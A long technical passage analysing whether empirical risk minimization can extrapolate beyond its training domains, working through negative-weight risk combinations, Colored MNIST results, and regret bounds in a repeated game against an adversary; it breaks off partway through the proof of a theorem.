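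Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. No negative weight on $p_1$ is valid, because $p_1/p_2=e^{1/2-x}$ grows without limit as $x$ falls. At $\alpha=1$ the combination $2p_2-p_1$ has mean 2, but it is not a normal distribution, since it is negative for all $x$ below about −0.19 and its "variance" is −1. The violation can be small. At $\alpha=0.1$ the negative part is less than 0.1% of the total. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the same example in terms of shares and extends it to any case where the distribution being removed has at least as large a variance as the other. A narrower normal distribution can be removed from a wider one up to a point, but the result is not normal.

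The condition is equivalent to a limit on how confidently one could guess an example's domain. If both domains are equally common, a weight of $-\alpha$ on domain 1 is valid only if no example has a probability above $(1+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$ of having come from that domain. This limit is about 92% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 67% at $\alpha=1$. One can usually tell which of two places a photograph came from, so for most image datasets hardly any negative weight would be valid.

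### Reweighting risks instead of probabilities

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They call the corners of their enlarged set "quasidistributions", which can give negative probabilities to some examples. They leave open when the weighted risks are convex and how negative probabilities affect training and the resulting predictor.

Their illustration has two binary inputs, independent within each of four training domains. The first input equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. They draw the set of combinations for $\alpha=0.5$, which is three times as wide in each direction as the set without negative weights. The first probability then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, but the second ranges from −0.7 to 1.7, which includes impossible values. Calculating the probabilities of all four pairs of inputs shows that the whole set is valid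 only for $\alpha$ up to 1/21, or about 0.05. A single $\alpha$ applies to every direction in which the domains differ, so it can be too large for one input while barely extending the range of another.

Krueger and colleagues explain negative probabilities in terms of losses. Giving an example a negative probability has the same effect as giving it a positive probability and reversing the sign of its loss, so the learner gains by doing badly on that example. This gain is limited because the adversary can always choose equal weights, which keeps the MM-REx objective from falling below the average training risk. If the loss on an easy domain rises far enough, that domain becomes the hardest and its weight turns positive. According to Krueger and colleagues, the net effect is to discourage confident predictions from features that vary across domains.

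Rosenfeld and colleagues also treat the combinations as reweighted risks, which lets them prove theorems without checking whether each combination corresponds to a distribution. The mathematics remains sound, but its link to extrapolation as most people understand it is weaker, because a theorem about all negative-weight combinations may depend on test "domains" from which nobody could draw an example.

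Even so, a reweighted risk can match the risk in a real domain when the reweighted probabilities are not a valid distribution. In the regression example, where a linear rule's expected error is a straight-line function of $\sigma^2$, weights of 1.5 on the domain with $\sigma^2=10$ and −0.5 on the domain with $\sigma^2=20$ give every linear rule the error it would have in a real domain with $\sigma^2=5$. Applying the same weights to the probabilities makes those of extreme values negative, because extreme values are far more common in the second domain. A weight below −1 on the second domain would correspond to a negative variance, so no real domain would match it.

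*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) gives conditions under which this kind of match is guaranteed. Its method minimizes the lowest training risk plus $\gamma$ times the weighted average amount by which the risks exceed it. For two equally weighted domains, this is the MM-REx objective with $\gamma=2(1+\alpha)$, so any $\gamma$ above 2 puts a negative weight on the easier domain. If linear causal relations among the variables stay fixed while the disturbances to them vary, and one training domain has the mildest disturbances, the method protects against real test domains with stronger disturbances than any in training, in the directions in which the training domains already differ. A larger $\gamma$ protects against stronger disturbances.

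The guarantee relies on squared loss and linear prediction, for which the risk depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the variables. Very different distributions can share these moments, so a quasidistribution can give the same risk as a real distribution. An image classifier's error rate depends on much more than these moments, and there is no similar guarantee that its reweighted risks match its risks on any real set of images.

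## How ERM does on a single unseen distribution

The simplest test of the belief that ERM cannot extrapolate is the one-round game, in which the learner commits to a predictor and an adversary then picks the worst allowed test distribution. Suppose the learner has enough data to know every training risk exactly, so there is no estimation error. ERM, group DRO and MM-REx then differ only in how they combine these risks, and we can work out small cases by hand.

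### Guessing a number

Suppose a learner must guess a number drawn from one of two training domains, and the loss is the squared error. The numbers have mean 0 in one domain and mean 1 in the other, with variance 1 in both, and 90% of the training data come from the mean-0 domain. In a domain with mean $m$ and the same variance, a guess $c$ has risk $1+(c-m)^2$, where the 1 is the variance, which no guess can remove.

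ERM's guess is the pooled mean, 0.1, which has a risk of 1.01 in the mean-0 domain and 1.81 in the mean-1 domain. The worst mixture is always one of the training domains, so ERM's worst risk over all mixtures is 1.81. Group DRO's guess is 0.5, which has a risk of 1.25 in both domains and therefore on every mixture. So in a single round ERM is not minimax-optimal even for interpolation, which it is thought to do well.

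ERM has the lower risk as long as the mean-1 domain has less than 30% of the mixture's weight, three times its share of the training data.

Weighting the two domains equally would fix ERM here, but only because they are equally noisy. If the variance in the mean-1 domain were 1.5, group DRO's estimate would be 0.75, and ERM would match it only with three quarters of the weight on that domain. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, the group DRO solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. When the risks are convex, group DRO is therefore equivalent to ERM with the right weights. ERM goes wrong because it weights each domain by its amount of data.

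There is a limit to how much harm this can do. Let $w_e$ be domain $e$'s share of the training data, and let $r^*$ be the lowest worst-case risk over mixtures that any predictor can achieve. If the loss is never negative, then

$$w_e R_e(f_{\text{ERM}})\ \le\ \sum_{e'} w_{e'}R_{e'}(f_{\text{ERM}})\ \le\ r^*.$$

The last step holds because the predictor that achieves $r^*$ has an average risk of at most $r^*$, and ERM's average is no higher. ERM's risk on domain $e$ is therefore at most $r^*/w_e$. With equal amounts of data from two domains, its worst risk over all mixtures is at most twice the best possible. If one domain supplies only 1% of the data, the factor rises to 100 and the bound is very weak.

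*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) also concludes that ERM is insufficient for test domains inside the convex hull of the training domains, but for a different reason. It bounds the test risk by a weighted sum of training risks plus a term for the distance between the test distribution and a mixture of the training distributions, and notes that ERM minimizes only the training risks. The conclusion is right, but the distance term can't be the reason when the test distribution is exactly a mixture of the training distributions. The distance is then zero if the bound uses that mixture's weights, and ERM falls short only because it weights the training risks differently.

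A test domain can lie between the training domains in the everyday sense without being a mixture of them. For example, a domain with mean 0.5 and variance 1 is not a mixture, because the equal mixture has variance 1.25. ERM's risk there is 1.16 and group DRO's is 1, so both do well. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) gives conditions under which minimizing the highest training risk also protects against domains of this kind, where the average outcome for each input is a weighted average of the average outcomes in the training domains.

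Negative weights don't change group DRO's answer in this example. A guess of 0.5 has the same risk in every training domain, so it is also MM-REx's guess for any $\alpha$. Its weighted risk stays at 1.25, while ERM's worst weighted risk is $1.81+0.8\alpha$. But 1.25 is unrealistically low. At $\alpha=1$, the worst combination for ERM has mean 2 and, as in the earlier example with normal distributions, a "variance" of −1. In a real domain with mean 2 and variance 1, a guess of 0.5 has a risk of 3.25.

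### The test domain of Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a cleaner test of extrapolation, because its test domain is a negative-weight combination and also a real distribution. We can call the training domains the 80% domain and the 90% domain, after how often the colour agrees with the label. The weights of 8 and −7 mentioned earlier come from

$$8\times 80\%-7\times 90\%=10\%.$$

The test domain is therefore a corner of the set of negative-weight combinations with $\alpha=7$.

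*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces each picture to two bits, one for what the shape suggests and one for the colour. The interesting choice is between following the colour and following the shape:

| Error rate | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80% domain | 20% | 25% |
| 90% domain | 10% | 25% |
| Average (ERM with equal data) | 15% | 25% |
| Highest (group DRO) | 20% | 25% |
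| Worst combination (MM-REx) | 20% + 10% × α | 25% |
| Test domain | 90% | 25% |

ERM and group DRO both select the colour rule. MM-REx selects the shape rule once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. At that point the adversary can reach a domain where the colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, as often as the shape does. No rule that combines the two bits has an error rate below 25% in that domain, so none can have a lower worst-case error than the shape rule.

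The learner only had to allow for the possibility that the agreement rate, which had already varied between 80% and 90%, might drop a little below 75%. It did not have to allow for the colours being reversed, as they are in the actual test domain, which lies fourteen times as far out as the 75% threshold when measured by $\alpha$.

Extrapolating in the other direction, with weights of −1 on the 80% domain and 2 on the 90% domain, gives a domain where the colour always agrees with the label. ERM's colour rule makes no errors there, while the shape rule is still wrong a quarter of the time, so Colored MNIST would have favoured ERM if this had been its test domain.

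The switch is gradual because networks minimize logarithmic loss rather than the error rate. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the colour outweighs the shape up to $\alpha=0.5$. Beyond that, the colour affects only how confident the predictions are, and from $\alpha=3$ the predictor doesn't use it at all. Weights of 4 and −3 are enough to reach a domain where the colour agrees with the label half the time and is therefore uninformative.

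### What trained networks did

The accuracies in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* follow this pattern closely:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM and group DRO do far worse than guessing on the test domain. The three methods designed for extrapolation come within a few points of a network trained without the colours. The differences among those three are about as large as the variation between runs, so I wouldn't draw any conclusions from their order.

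ERM and group DRO also score above 85% in training, which no rule based only on colour and shape can do. Krueger and colleagues take such scores as a sign that a network has memorized some of its training pictures. Colour still dominates what ERM learns. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) plots an ERM network's features for this task in two dimensions, and they form two distinct clusters, one for each colour.

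Krueger and colleagues also trained networks with increasingly strong V-REx penalties. The higher of the two training-domain risks was lowest at a penalty weight of 100, so group DRO would have selected that network. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made performance more even across domains with other agreement rates. On this dataset, at least, a learner has to give up some performance on both training domains to do well on the test domain.

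A serious problem with these results, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, is that they come from tuning on the test domain. Krueger and colleagues copied the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. On new pictures from the training domains, the colour rule is right 85% of the time on average and the shape rule 75%, so anyone who chose a model by its accuracy there would choose the colour rule. When Krueger and colleagues tuned on the training domains alone, V-REx had practically no lead over ERM. Yoshida and Slavakis likewise note that penalty-based IRM methods often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM.

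Results on harder versions of the dataset depend heavily on the settings. Krueger and colleagues made the training domains also differ in their mix of labels, digits or shades of colour, and tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. With strong imbalances, V-REx beat random guessing in 4.4% of trials for labels, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades, while IRM never did. V-REx did better than IRM, as they claim, but someone without access to the test domain would most likely have chosen settings that did no better than random guessing.

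*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) reports a similar experiment with four training domains and a misleading marker on the digits. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With a strong penalty, V-REx cut the network's response to the marker to about 9% of its level under ERM, while group DRO left much of it in place. V-REx raised the AUC on shifted test data from 0.217 under ERM to 0.545, which is barely better than chance, even though the same V-REx networks had an AUC of 0.961 on clean digits. Making a network rely much less on a misleading feature may therefore not be enough for it to perform well on shifted data.

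### A model that cannot tell its inputs apart

ERM can also lose without any misleading feature. In an example from the appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, there are two kinds of input, COSTLY and CHEAP. The model has to say which kind it faces but is too limited to tell them apart, so it can only choose how often to give each answer. Answering COSTLY for a CHEAP input costs 2, and answering CHEAP for a COSTLY input costs 4. If a share $q$ of the inputs is COSTLY and the model answers CHEAP with probability $p$, its risk is

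$$R_q(p)=2(1-p)(1-q)+4pq.$$

(The appendix describes $p$ as the probability of answering COSTLY, but the formula is right only if it is the probability of answering CHEAP.)

Suppose 10% of inputs are COSTLY in one training domain and 20% in the other. Both ERM and group DRO choose to always answer CHEAP, which has risks of 0.4 and 0.8 in the two domains. If every test input is COSTLY, the risk of this policy rises to 4. Answering CHEAP a third of the time has a risk of 4/3 whatever the share of COSTLY inputs, which is the lowest worst-case risk over all possible shares. MM-REx selects this second policy once $\alpha$ exceeds 4/3, because the adversary can then push the share of COSTLY inputs above one third.

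Group DRO reaches the same solution if the training domains' shares lie on both sides of one third. With shares of 20% and 60%, for example, it answers CHEAP a third of the time. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from each domain always answers COSTLY, which gives it a worst risk of 1.6. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that their approach doesn't depend on where the training domains lie.

This protection more than doubles the average risk in the domains with 10% and 20% COSTLY inputs, from 0.6 for always answering CHEAP to 4/3. Always answering CHEAP remains the better choice until a third of the inputs are COSTLY. The problem also arises only because the model can't tell the two kinds of input apart. A model that could would have zero risk in both domains, and so under any weights, positive or negative, and ERM would then do as well as any other method. Arjovsky and colleagues make a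 related point in the dialogue at the end of their paper, that ERM is especially useful when some available predictor makes no errors.

### When one domain is simply noisier

Equalizing risks can favour a worse classifier when some domains have noisier labels than others. Suppose that, in a version of the digit task without colour, random flips affect 25% of the labels in one domain and 35% in the other. The correct rule, which uses shape, has error rates of 25% and 35%, so its worst weighted error rate is $35\%+10\%\times\alpha$. Random guessing has an error rate of 50% in both domains, so MM-REx selects it once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5.

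At $\alpha=1.5$ the adversary can reach a domain where half the labels are flipped, and no predictor beats random guessing there. A learner who thinks this could happen should accept random guessing, but one who expects the noise to stay between 25% and 35% would give up 15 to 25 percentage points of accuracy by doing so, without any benefit.

The linear regression experiments of Krueger and colleagues show the same drawback. They measured the squared error in the learned weights on the causes and the effects of the outcome. When the noise in the effects varied between domains, risk extrapolation did about as well as IRM, with errors below 0.01. When the noise in the outcome varied, risk extrapolation's error in the weights on the effects reached 19.2 in one version of the task, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

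One remedy is to subtract from the risk on each domain the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve there. This difference is the regret on that domain (not the regret over repeated rounds), and *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* treats it as one of the quantities a learner might keep low. In the example with noisy labels, the shape rule has zero regret in both domains, so the learner keeps it.

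The same correction ruins the result on Colored MNIST. The colour rule is the best rule in each training domain, so its regret is zero in both, and a negative weight, however large, does not penalize it. The variance correction that Krueger and colleagues tried had a similar side effect. In one task where the uncorrected method had worked, the correction raised the error in the weights on the causes from 0.001 to 0.816.

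Training risks alone cannot distinguish an unreliable feature from a noisy domain, so someone has to decide which kind of change to expect.

### The four claims in a single round

ERM does reasonably well on mixtures if every domain supplied a fair share of the data, but group DRO has the better guarantee. The claim that ERM does badly beyond the training domains holds for the worst case, because ERM's worst weighted risk grows without limit, in proportion to $\alpha$, whenever its training risks differ. The claim does not hold for every domain beyond the training domains. One exception is the domain where colour always predicts the label correctly.

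Some other method does better than ERM almost by definition, because a method that minimizes the worst risk over a set of test distributions cannot have a higher worst risk on that set. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) does this for linear regression without using negative probabilities. It defines a set of distributions that reaches beyond the training domains, calculates the highest risk in the set exactly, and minimizes it. An actual distribution attains that highest risk. The hard part is choosing a set that contains the domains where the predictor will be used. MM-REx succeeds on Colored MNIST largely because the dataset's domains differ in only one respect, which also changes at test time.

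Extrapolation can worsen the best guarantee any learner could achieve, but only mildly. As $\alpha$ grows, this guarantee on Colored MNIST rises from an error rate of 20% to 25% and then stops getting worse. In the COSTLY and CHEAP example with shares of 10% and 20%, it rises from 0.8 to 4/3 and stops. In the guessing game it doesn't change at all. In general, it is never worse than the lowest risk achievable by a predictor with equal risk on every training domain, if one exists. These figures assume that the learner knows every risk and has unlimited computation to find the best predictor, so they don't show whether extrapolation takes more data or computation.

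## Repeated tests on mixtures: why ERM is optimal

ERM does not have the best guarantee against a single worst mixture, as the guessing game showed. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result more favourable to ERM when the learner faces a series of test distributions and retrains after each one.

### The game

Write $\beta$ for the parameters of a predictor and $f_e(\beta)$ for its risk on domain $e$. The learner and the adversary both know the $E$ domains and the loss from the start. Each round $t$ then goes as follows:

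1. The learner chooses parameters $\beta_t$.
2. The adversary chooses mixture weights $\lambda_t$.
3. The learner pays the risk on that mixture, $f_t(\beta_t)=\sum_e\lambda_{t,e}f_e(\beta_t)$.
4. The learner sees the test distribution and goes on to the next round.

After $T$ rounds, the learner's *regret* is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

The second term is the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen by someone who already knows all $T$ test distributions. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss approaches that predictor's average loss, or falls below it.

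The learner does no training before the first round, and the domains only determine which test distributions can occur. Rosenfeld and colleagues recover the usual setting, where a learner trains on several domains and is then tested on a new one, by starting the game with one round on each training domain.

In this game, ERM chooses the predictor with the lowest total risk on the distributions seen so far:

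$$\beta_t=\arg\min_\beta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}f_s(\beta).$$

Researchers in online learning call this rule *Follow-the-Leader* because it always picks the predictor with the best record so far. *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, Agarwal and Kale, 2007) notes that game theorists had considered it for over 50 years.

A mixture of mixtures is again a mixture, so the total past risk is $t-1$ times the risk on one average mixture. The learner already knows the domains, so it only has to learn their average proportions.

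### Six rounds

Two domains with risks $\beta^2$ and $(\beta-1)^2$ give the guessing game without the noise. ERM starts at $\beta=0$, and the adversary alternates between the domains, beginning with the second. The best predictor for the rounds so far is the average of their targets, which are 1 for the second domain and 0 for the first.

| Round | ERM's choice | Risk function | Loss | Increase in regret |
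|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $(\beta-1)^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | $\beta^2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | $(\beta-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2/3 | $\beta^2$ | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 1/2 | $(\beta-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3/5 | $\beta^2$ | 0.36 | 0.06 |

ERM's total loss is 3.30. The best fixed predictor, $\beta=1/2$, has a loss of 0.25 in every round and 1.5 in total, so ERM's regret is about 1.80.

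In each round, ERM's regret rises by its loss in that round divided by the round number. Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz's *Mind the Duality Gap* gives the formula behind this, which bounds Follow-the-Leader's regret in general and is exact for squared loss. ERM's loss soon settles near 0.25 per round, so its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\tfrac14\ln T$. If the alternation continues, regret is about 2.53 after 100 rounds and 3.10 after 1,000.

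### Why regret and not worst-case loss

Rosenfeld and colleagues first consider the game without the comparison to a fixed predictor. The learner would try only to keep its total loss low against an adversary that always picks the worst mixture. Every round would then repeat the one-round game. The learner would play the group DRO solution, the adversary would give the same reply, and neither would learn anything.

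Their second reason is that test distributions are rarely adversarial. A learner that keeps seeing the same test distribution should expect to see it again and switch to the best predictor for it, even if that predictor has a higher worst-case risk.

In the example with two domains, the group DRO solution is $\beta=1/2$. If every one of 1,000 tests comes from the second domain, a learner that always plays $1/2$ pays 250, while ERM pays 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Retraining group DRO on the distributions seen so far doesn't solve the problem. If the first test comes from the first domain and the other 999 from the second, group DRO stays at $1/2$ from the third round on, because it guards equally against both. Its regret is again about 250, while ERM's is below 1. (On the alternating sequence, always playing $1/2$ gives no regret at all, so group DRO does better there.)

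The repeated game also changes ERM's results on Colored MNIST. Suppose ERM has had one round each on the 80% and 90% domains and then faces the 10% domain repeatedly. On the first test it relies on colour and fails as before. Adding that domain to the other two lowers the average agreement between colour and label to 60%, so shape becomes the better predictor and ERM's error falls to 25% on the second test. From about the tenth test on, it uses colour in reverse and is wrong only 10% of the time. ERM's well-known failure on this dataset would therefore happen only once, provided that someone labels the test pictures afterwards.

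Low regret is also useful when the test domains are random draws from a fixed population, because the learner's average loss then approaches that of the predictor with the lowest expected loss over the population. Rosenfeld and colleagues present their game as a supplement to one-round analysis.

### The lower bound

Let $V_t$ be the regret after $t$ rounds when both players play as well as possible. Theorem 1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues states that

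$$V_t>\frac{g^2\,\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\,\log t.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvature (second derivative) of any domain's risk, in any direction and at any parameters. The theorem requires $\sigma_{\min}>0$, so every risk must be strongly convex. The remaining symbol, $g$, measures how much the domains disagree:

$$g=\min_\beta\max_\lambda\|\nabla f_\lambda(\beta)\|.$$

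For any predictor the learner chooses, the adversary can find a mixture whose risk has a slope of magnitude at least $g$ at that predictor. In the example, both curvatures are 2. The slopes are 1 and −1 at $\beta=1/2$, and one of them is steeper at any other point, so $g=1$. The bound is then $(\log t)/32$, or about 0.06 after six rounds.

A matching upper bound was already known. If the slopes at ERM's choices never exceed $G$, then

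$$\text{regret of ERM}\ \le\ \frac{G^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}\,(1+\log T).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues credit this to Hazan and colleagues, who prove it for online gradient descent. That algorithm takes one step downhill on the latest loss instead of retraining on everything. Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz prove it for Follow-the-Leader itself. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) treats the example above, squared loss on the interval from 0 to 1, and also finds logarithmic regret.

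Together, the two bounds show that ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation. Rosenfeld and colleagues understandably find this somewhat surprising. The adversary can only mix a handful of known risks, yet the learner can't achieve a slower rate of regret growth than against an adversary who can pick any strongly convex function.

The optimality concerns the rate of growth. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of

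$$8\left(\frac{G\,\sigma_{\max}}{g\,\sigma_{\min}}\right)^2,$$

which is 32 in the example. If $G=g$ but the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, the factor is 80,000. In principle, another learner could have far lower regret than ERM at the same rate.

*Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*, by Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues, proves that Follow-the-Leader is exactly optimal in a larger game, where the adversary may choose any function with at least a given curvature and a slope of at most $G$ at the learner's choice. The game must also limit how far the learner can stray from the leader. Otherwise the learner could achieve negative regret by jumping between two distant points, because the slope is bounded only at the point it has just chosen.

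For mixtures, ERM is not exactly optimal. In the two-domain example, choosing a mixture amounts to choosing a target between 0 and 1. Abernethy and colleagues report that Takimoto and Warmuth solved the game with bounded targets. Scaled to this example, the best achievable regret grows like $\tfrac14(\log T-\log\log T)$, and the optimal learner uses a biased version of the average. ERM's regret is at most $\tfrac14\log T$ plus a constant, so it is close to optimal here.

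### The proof, and a gap in it

The proof shows that round $t$ can add a constant divided by $t$ to the regret. The theorem follows because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1t$ is more than $\log t$. Abernethy and colleagues add up the regret round by round in the same way for their larger game.

Let $\beta^*$ be the choice ERM would make in round $t$. If the learner's choice is a distance $r$ from $\beta^*$, the adversary can choose the average of all past mixtures. ERM's choice minimizes the risk on that average, so the learner's risk is at least $\tfrac12\sigma_{\min}r^2$ higher than ERM's.

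If the learner has stayed close to $\beta^*$, the adversary can pick a mixture whose risk has a slope of at least $g$ at the learner's choice. In hindsight, a predictor shifted slightly in the direction that lowers this risk would have been better. The shift must be small because moving away from $\beta^*$ raises the total loss on the earlier rounds. A shift of order $g/(t\sigma_{\max})$ still lowers the total loss over all rounds, by an amount of order $g^2/(t\sigma_{\max})$.

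This second reply doesn't always work, because the learner may have moved slightly from $\beta^*$ in exactly the direction that the adversary's slope favours. The preprint's proof misses this possibility because of a sign error in its last lemma.

The example shows that the gap is real. Suppose the first 99 rounds all have the risk $(\beta-1)^2$, so ERM chooses 1 in round 100. If the adversary switches to $\beta^2$, ERM's regret rises by 0.01. If a learner chooses 0.995 instead, its regret rises by only 0.000025 whether or not the adversary switches, and no mixture of the two risks raises it more. According to the proof, the adversary should always be able to raise regret by at least $1/3200$, or about 0.0003.

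The logarithmic rate still holds, because the adversary can avoid such lopsided histories. It could draw a domain at random each round, with fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know. After $t$ rounds, the learner can estimate these probabilities only with a squared error of order $1/t$. Its predictor is therefore off by a similar amount, which by strong convexity adds an expected loss of order $1/t$ per round. The argument works whenever no single predictor is best on every domain, though its constant may differ from the one in Theorem 1. It also shows that random tests in unknown proportions are enough to cause logarithmic regret, even without a malicious adversary.

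### One more domain

Rosenfeld and colleagues use the same proof to show that a learner that has seen $t$ distributions must suffer additional regret of order at least $1/t$ in one more round, and that ERM attains this rate (Corollary 1). They believe this is the first such bound for the usual setting, in which a learner trains on several domains and then faces a new one.

The lopsided history above is a counterexample to the corollary as stated, because the extra regret in that history can shrink like $1/t^2$. The corollary does hold for balanced histories. After 100 rounds split equally between the two domains, ERM chooses $1/2$, and the next round adds $1/404$ to its regret whichever domain comes up. No other choice guarantees a smaller increase in that round.

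The corollary allows test error to stay the same as the number of training domains grows. ERM's loss is 0.25 in round 101, just as it was in round 3. Only the additional regret has become small, because the best fixed predictor's loss in that round is also about 0.25. Seeing more domains brings the learner closer to the best compromise between them, but does not improve that compromise.

### How far the domains disagree

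With squared loss and a separate target for each domain, $g$ is twice the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the targets. Doubling the distances between the targets quadruples the lower bound. Adding a domain whose target lies inside the ball does not change the bound, so the number of domains has no direct effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues see this as the right behaviour, because a learner should have less regret when the domains' best predictors are similar. They suggest that learning a suitable representation of the inputs could make these predictors more similar.

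If one predictor minimizes the risk on every domain, the gradient of each risk is zero there, so $g=0$ and the lower bound is zero. A learner that plays this predictor has zero regret. ERM finds it after one round, because each strongly convex risk has only one minimum.

Image datasets may be close to this case if the pictures change between domains but their mapping to labels does not, and if the model is flexible enough. Theorem 1 then gives no reason to prefer ERM, because any method that finds the common predictor has the same regret after the first round. The theorem is informative when domains conflict, either because the mapping to labels differs between them or because the model is too limited to fit every domain at once.

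### Losses that do not curve

ERM's guarantee depends on strong convexity. For example, if two domains have risks $\beta$ and $-\beta$, with $\beta$ ranging from −1 to 1, both risks are convex but have no curvature. Their mixtures are straight lines, which can have any slope between −1 and 1.

ERM starts at 0, and the adversary first plays a slope of $1/2$, using weights of $3/4$ and $1/4$. The total slope is now positive, so ERM moves to −1. The adversary then plays a slope of −1, which gives ERM a loss of 1 and makes the total slope $-1/2$. ERM moves to 1, the adversary plays a slope of 1, and the pattern repeats. ERM has a loss of 1 in every round after the first. The total slope is always $1/2$ or $-1/2$, so the best fixed predictor has a total loss of $-1/2$. ERM's regret is therefore $T-\tfrac12$, which is 999.5 after 1,000 rounds.

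Hazan et al. and Abernethy et al. both point out that Follow-the-Leader can fail in this way on linear losses. Online gradient descent does much better. Abernethy et al. cite a bound of $\tfrac12DG\sqrt T$, where $D$ is the width of the parameter set, and for the same 1,000 rounds this bound is about 32. So without curvature, another method beats ERM by a wide margin even when every test distribution is a mixture of known domains.

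Curvature ensures that one new test moves the minimum of the average over many earlier tests only slightly. Without it, the minimum sits at one end of the interval, and a tiny change in the total slope can move it to the other end.

*Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (2017) notes that curvature in the set of allowed parameters can also speed up learning when the losses are linear, but an interval has no such curvature.

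Whether the condition holds depends on the model. In linear regression with squared loss, the risk on a domain is strongly convex if the features vary in every direction within that domain. The loss on a single example curves in only one direction, but the game uses risks over whole distributions. The condition fails if some feature is constant throughout one of the domains. Adding a penalty on large weights restores strong convexity, and Kakade and Shalev-Shwartz note that many learning problems are strongly convex for this reason. The regret guarantee then applies to the penalized loss. The risk of a neural network is generally not even convex in the weights, so the theorem does not cover ERM as people most often use it.

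Rosenfeld and colleagues treat only strongly convex losses and leave the convex case to future work. They suggest that their techniques would extend to it, and that the gap in regret between interpolation and extrapolation might then disappear. The example with straight lines suggests that plain ERM would also no longer be optimal in that case.

### Labels after every test

In step 4 of the game, the learner sees the full test distribution, including the labels. Domain generalization usually gives the learner no data from the test domain, but the repeated game relaxes this rule once each round is over. Rosenfeld and colleagues do this deliberately, because they want to measure how well a learner adapts as it meets new domains. A hospital may eventually learn the correct diagnoses for its patients, but many deployed classifiers never get such feedback.

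Unlimited data from each distribution is a milder assumption. Suppose each domain's numbers have variance 1 and the learner gets only 10 examples per round. For a sequence of tests fixed in advance, sampling error adds about $\tfrac1{10}\log T$ to ERM's expected regret, so the regret still grows logarithmically.

Uneven amounts of data are a bigger problem, as they were in a single round, because Follow-the-Leader weights all past tests equally, while ordinary ERM gives more weight to tests with more data. If tests from the two domains alternate but the first domain supplies nine times as much data, ERM again predicts about 0.1. Its average loss is 0.41 per round, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed predictor, so its regret keeps growing by 0.16 per round. The theorem's conclusion that ERM is optimal therefore applies to a version of ERM that first balances the test distributions.

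### When every fixed predictor is poor

Regret compares the learner with the best single predictor, which may itself be bad. Suppose two domains have the same inputs but opposite labels and appear equally often. Every fixed classifier is then wrong half the time on average, so a learner with almost no regret can still do no better than guessing.

Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that the comparison must be with something achievable, because otherwise the adversary could force a constant regret in every round. Hazan and colleagues also reject a comparison with the best choice for each round, which they say becomes trivial in many applications. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the tests are so varied that the best fixed predictor is invariant, low regret guarantees that the learner's average loss approaches that predictor's. ERM would then do as well as a method designed to find invariance,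 without searching for it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also say the benefits of their framework are easy to see when change is gradual. But a fixed predictor is a weak standard in that setting. If the weight on the second domain rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 rounds, the best fixed predictor has a total loss of 250 and ERM has about 250.1, so ERM's regret is almost zero. A learner that plays the best predictor for the previous round has a total loss of about 167, which is close to the lowest possible. ERM does worse because it gives old tests as much weight as recent ones. On the alternating sequence, ERM does better, with a total loss of about 253, compared with about 1,000 for the learner that follows the previous round.

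## Repeated tests with negative weights: where the difficulty comes from

Suppose the adversary in the repeated game may also choose combinations with negative weights, none below $-\alpha$, while the other rules stay the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove three theorems about this game. In each proof, the adversary subtracts one strongly convex risk from another, and the difference does not curve upwards everywhere. In the simplest case, the risks are $\beta^2$ and $4\beta^2$, and weights of 2 and −1 give $-2\beta^2$, which curves downwards.

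### An adversary that sees the predictor

Theorem 2 states that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. The proof uses two domains and a single parameter $\beta$, with risks

$$f_1(\beta)=\beta^2,\qquad f_2(\beta)=\beta^4+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\beta^2.$$

Weights of $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ give the combination

$$(1+\alpha)f_1-\alpha f_2=\left(\alpha+\tfrac12\right)\beta^2-\alpha\beta^4,$$

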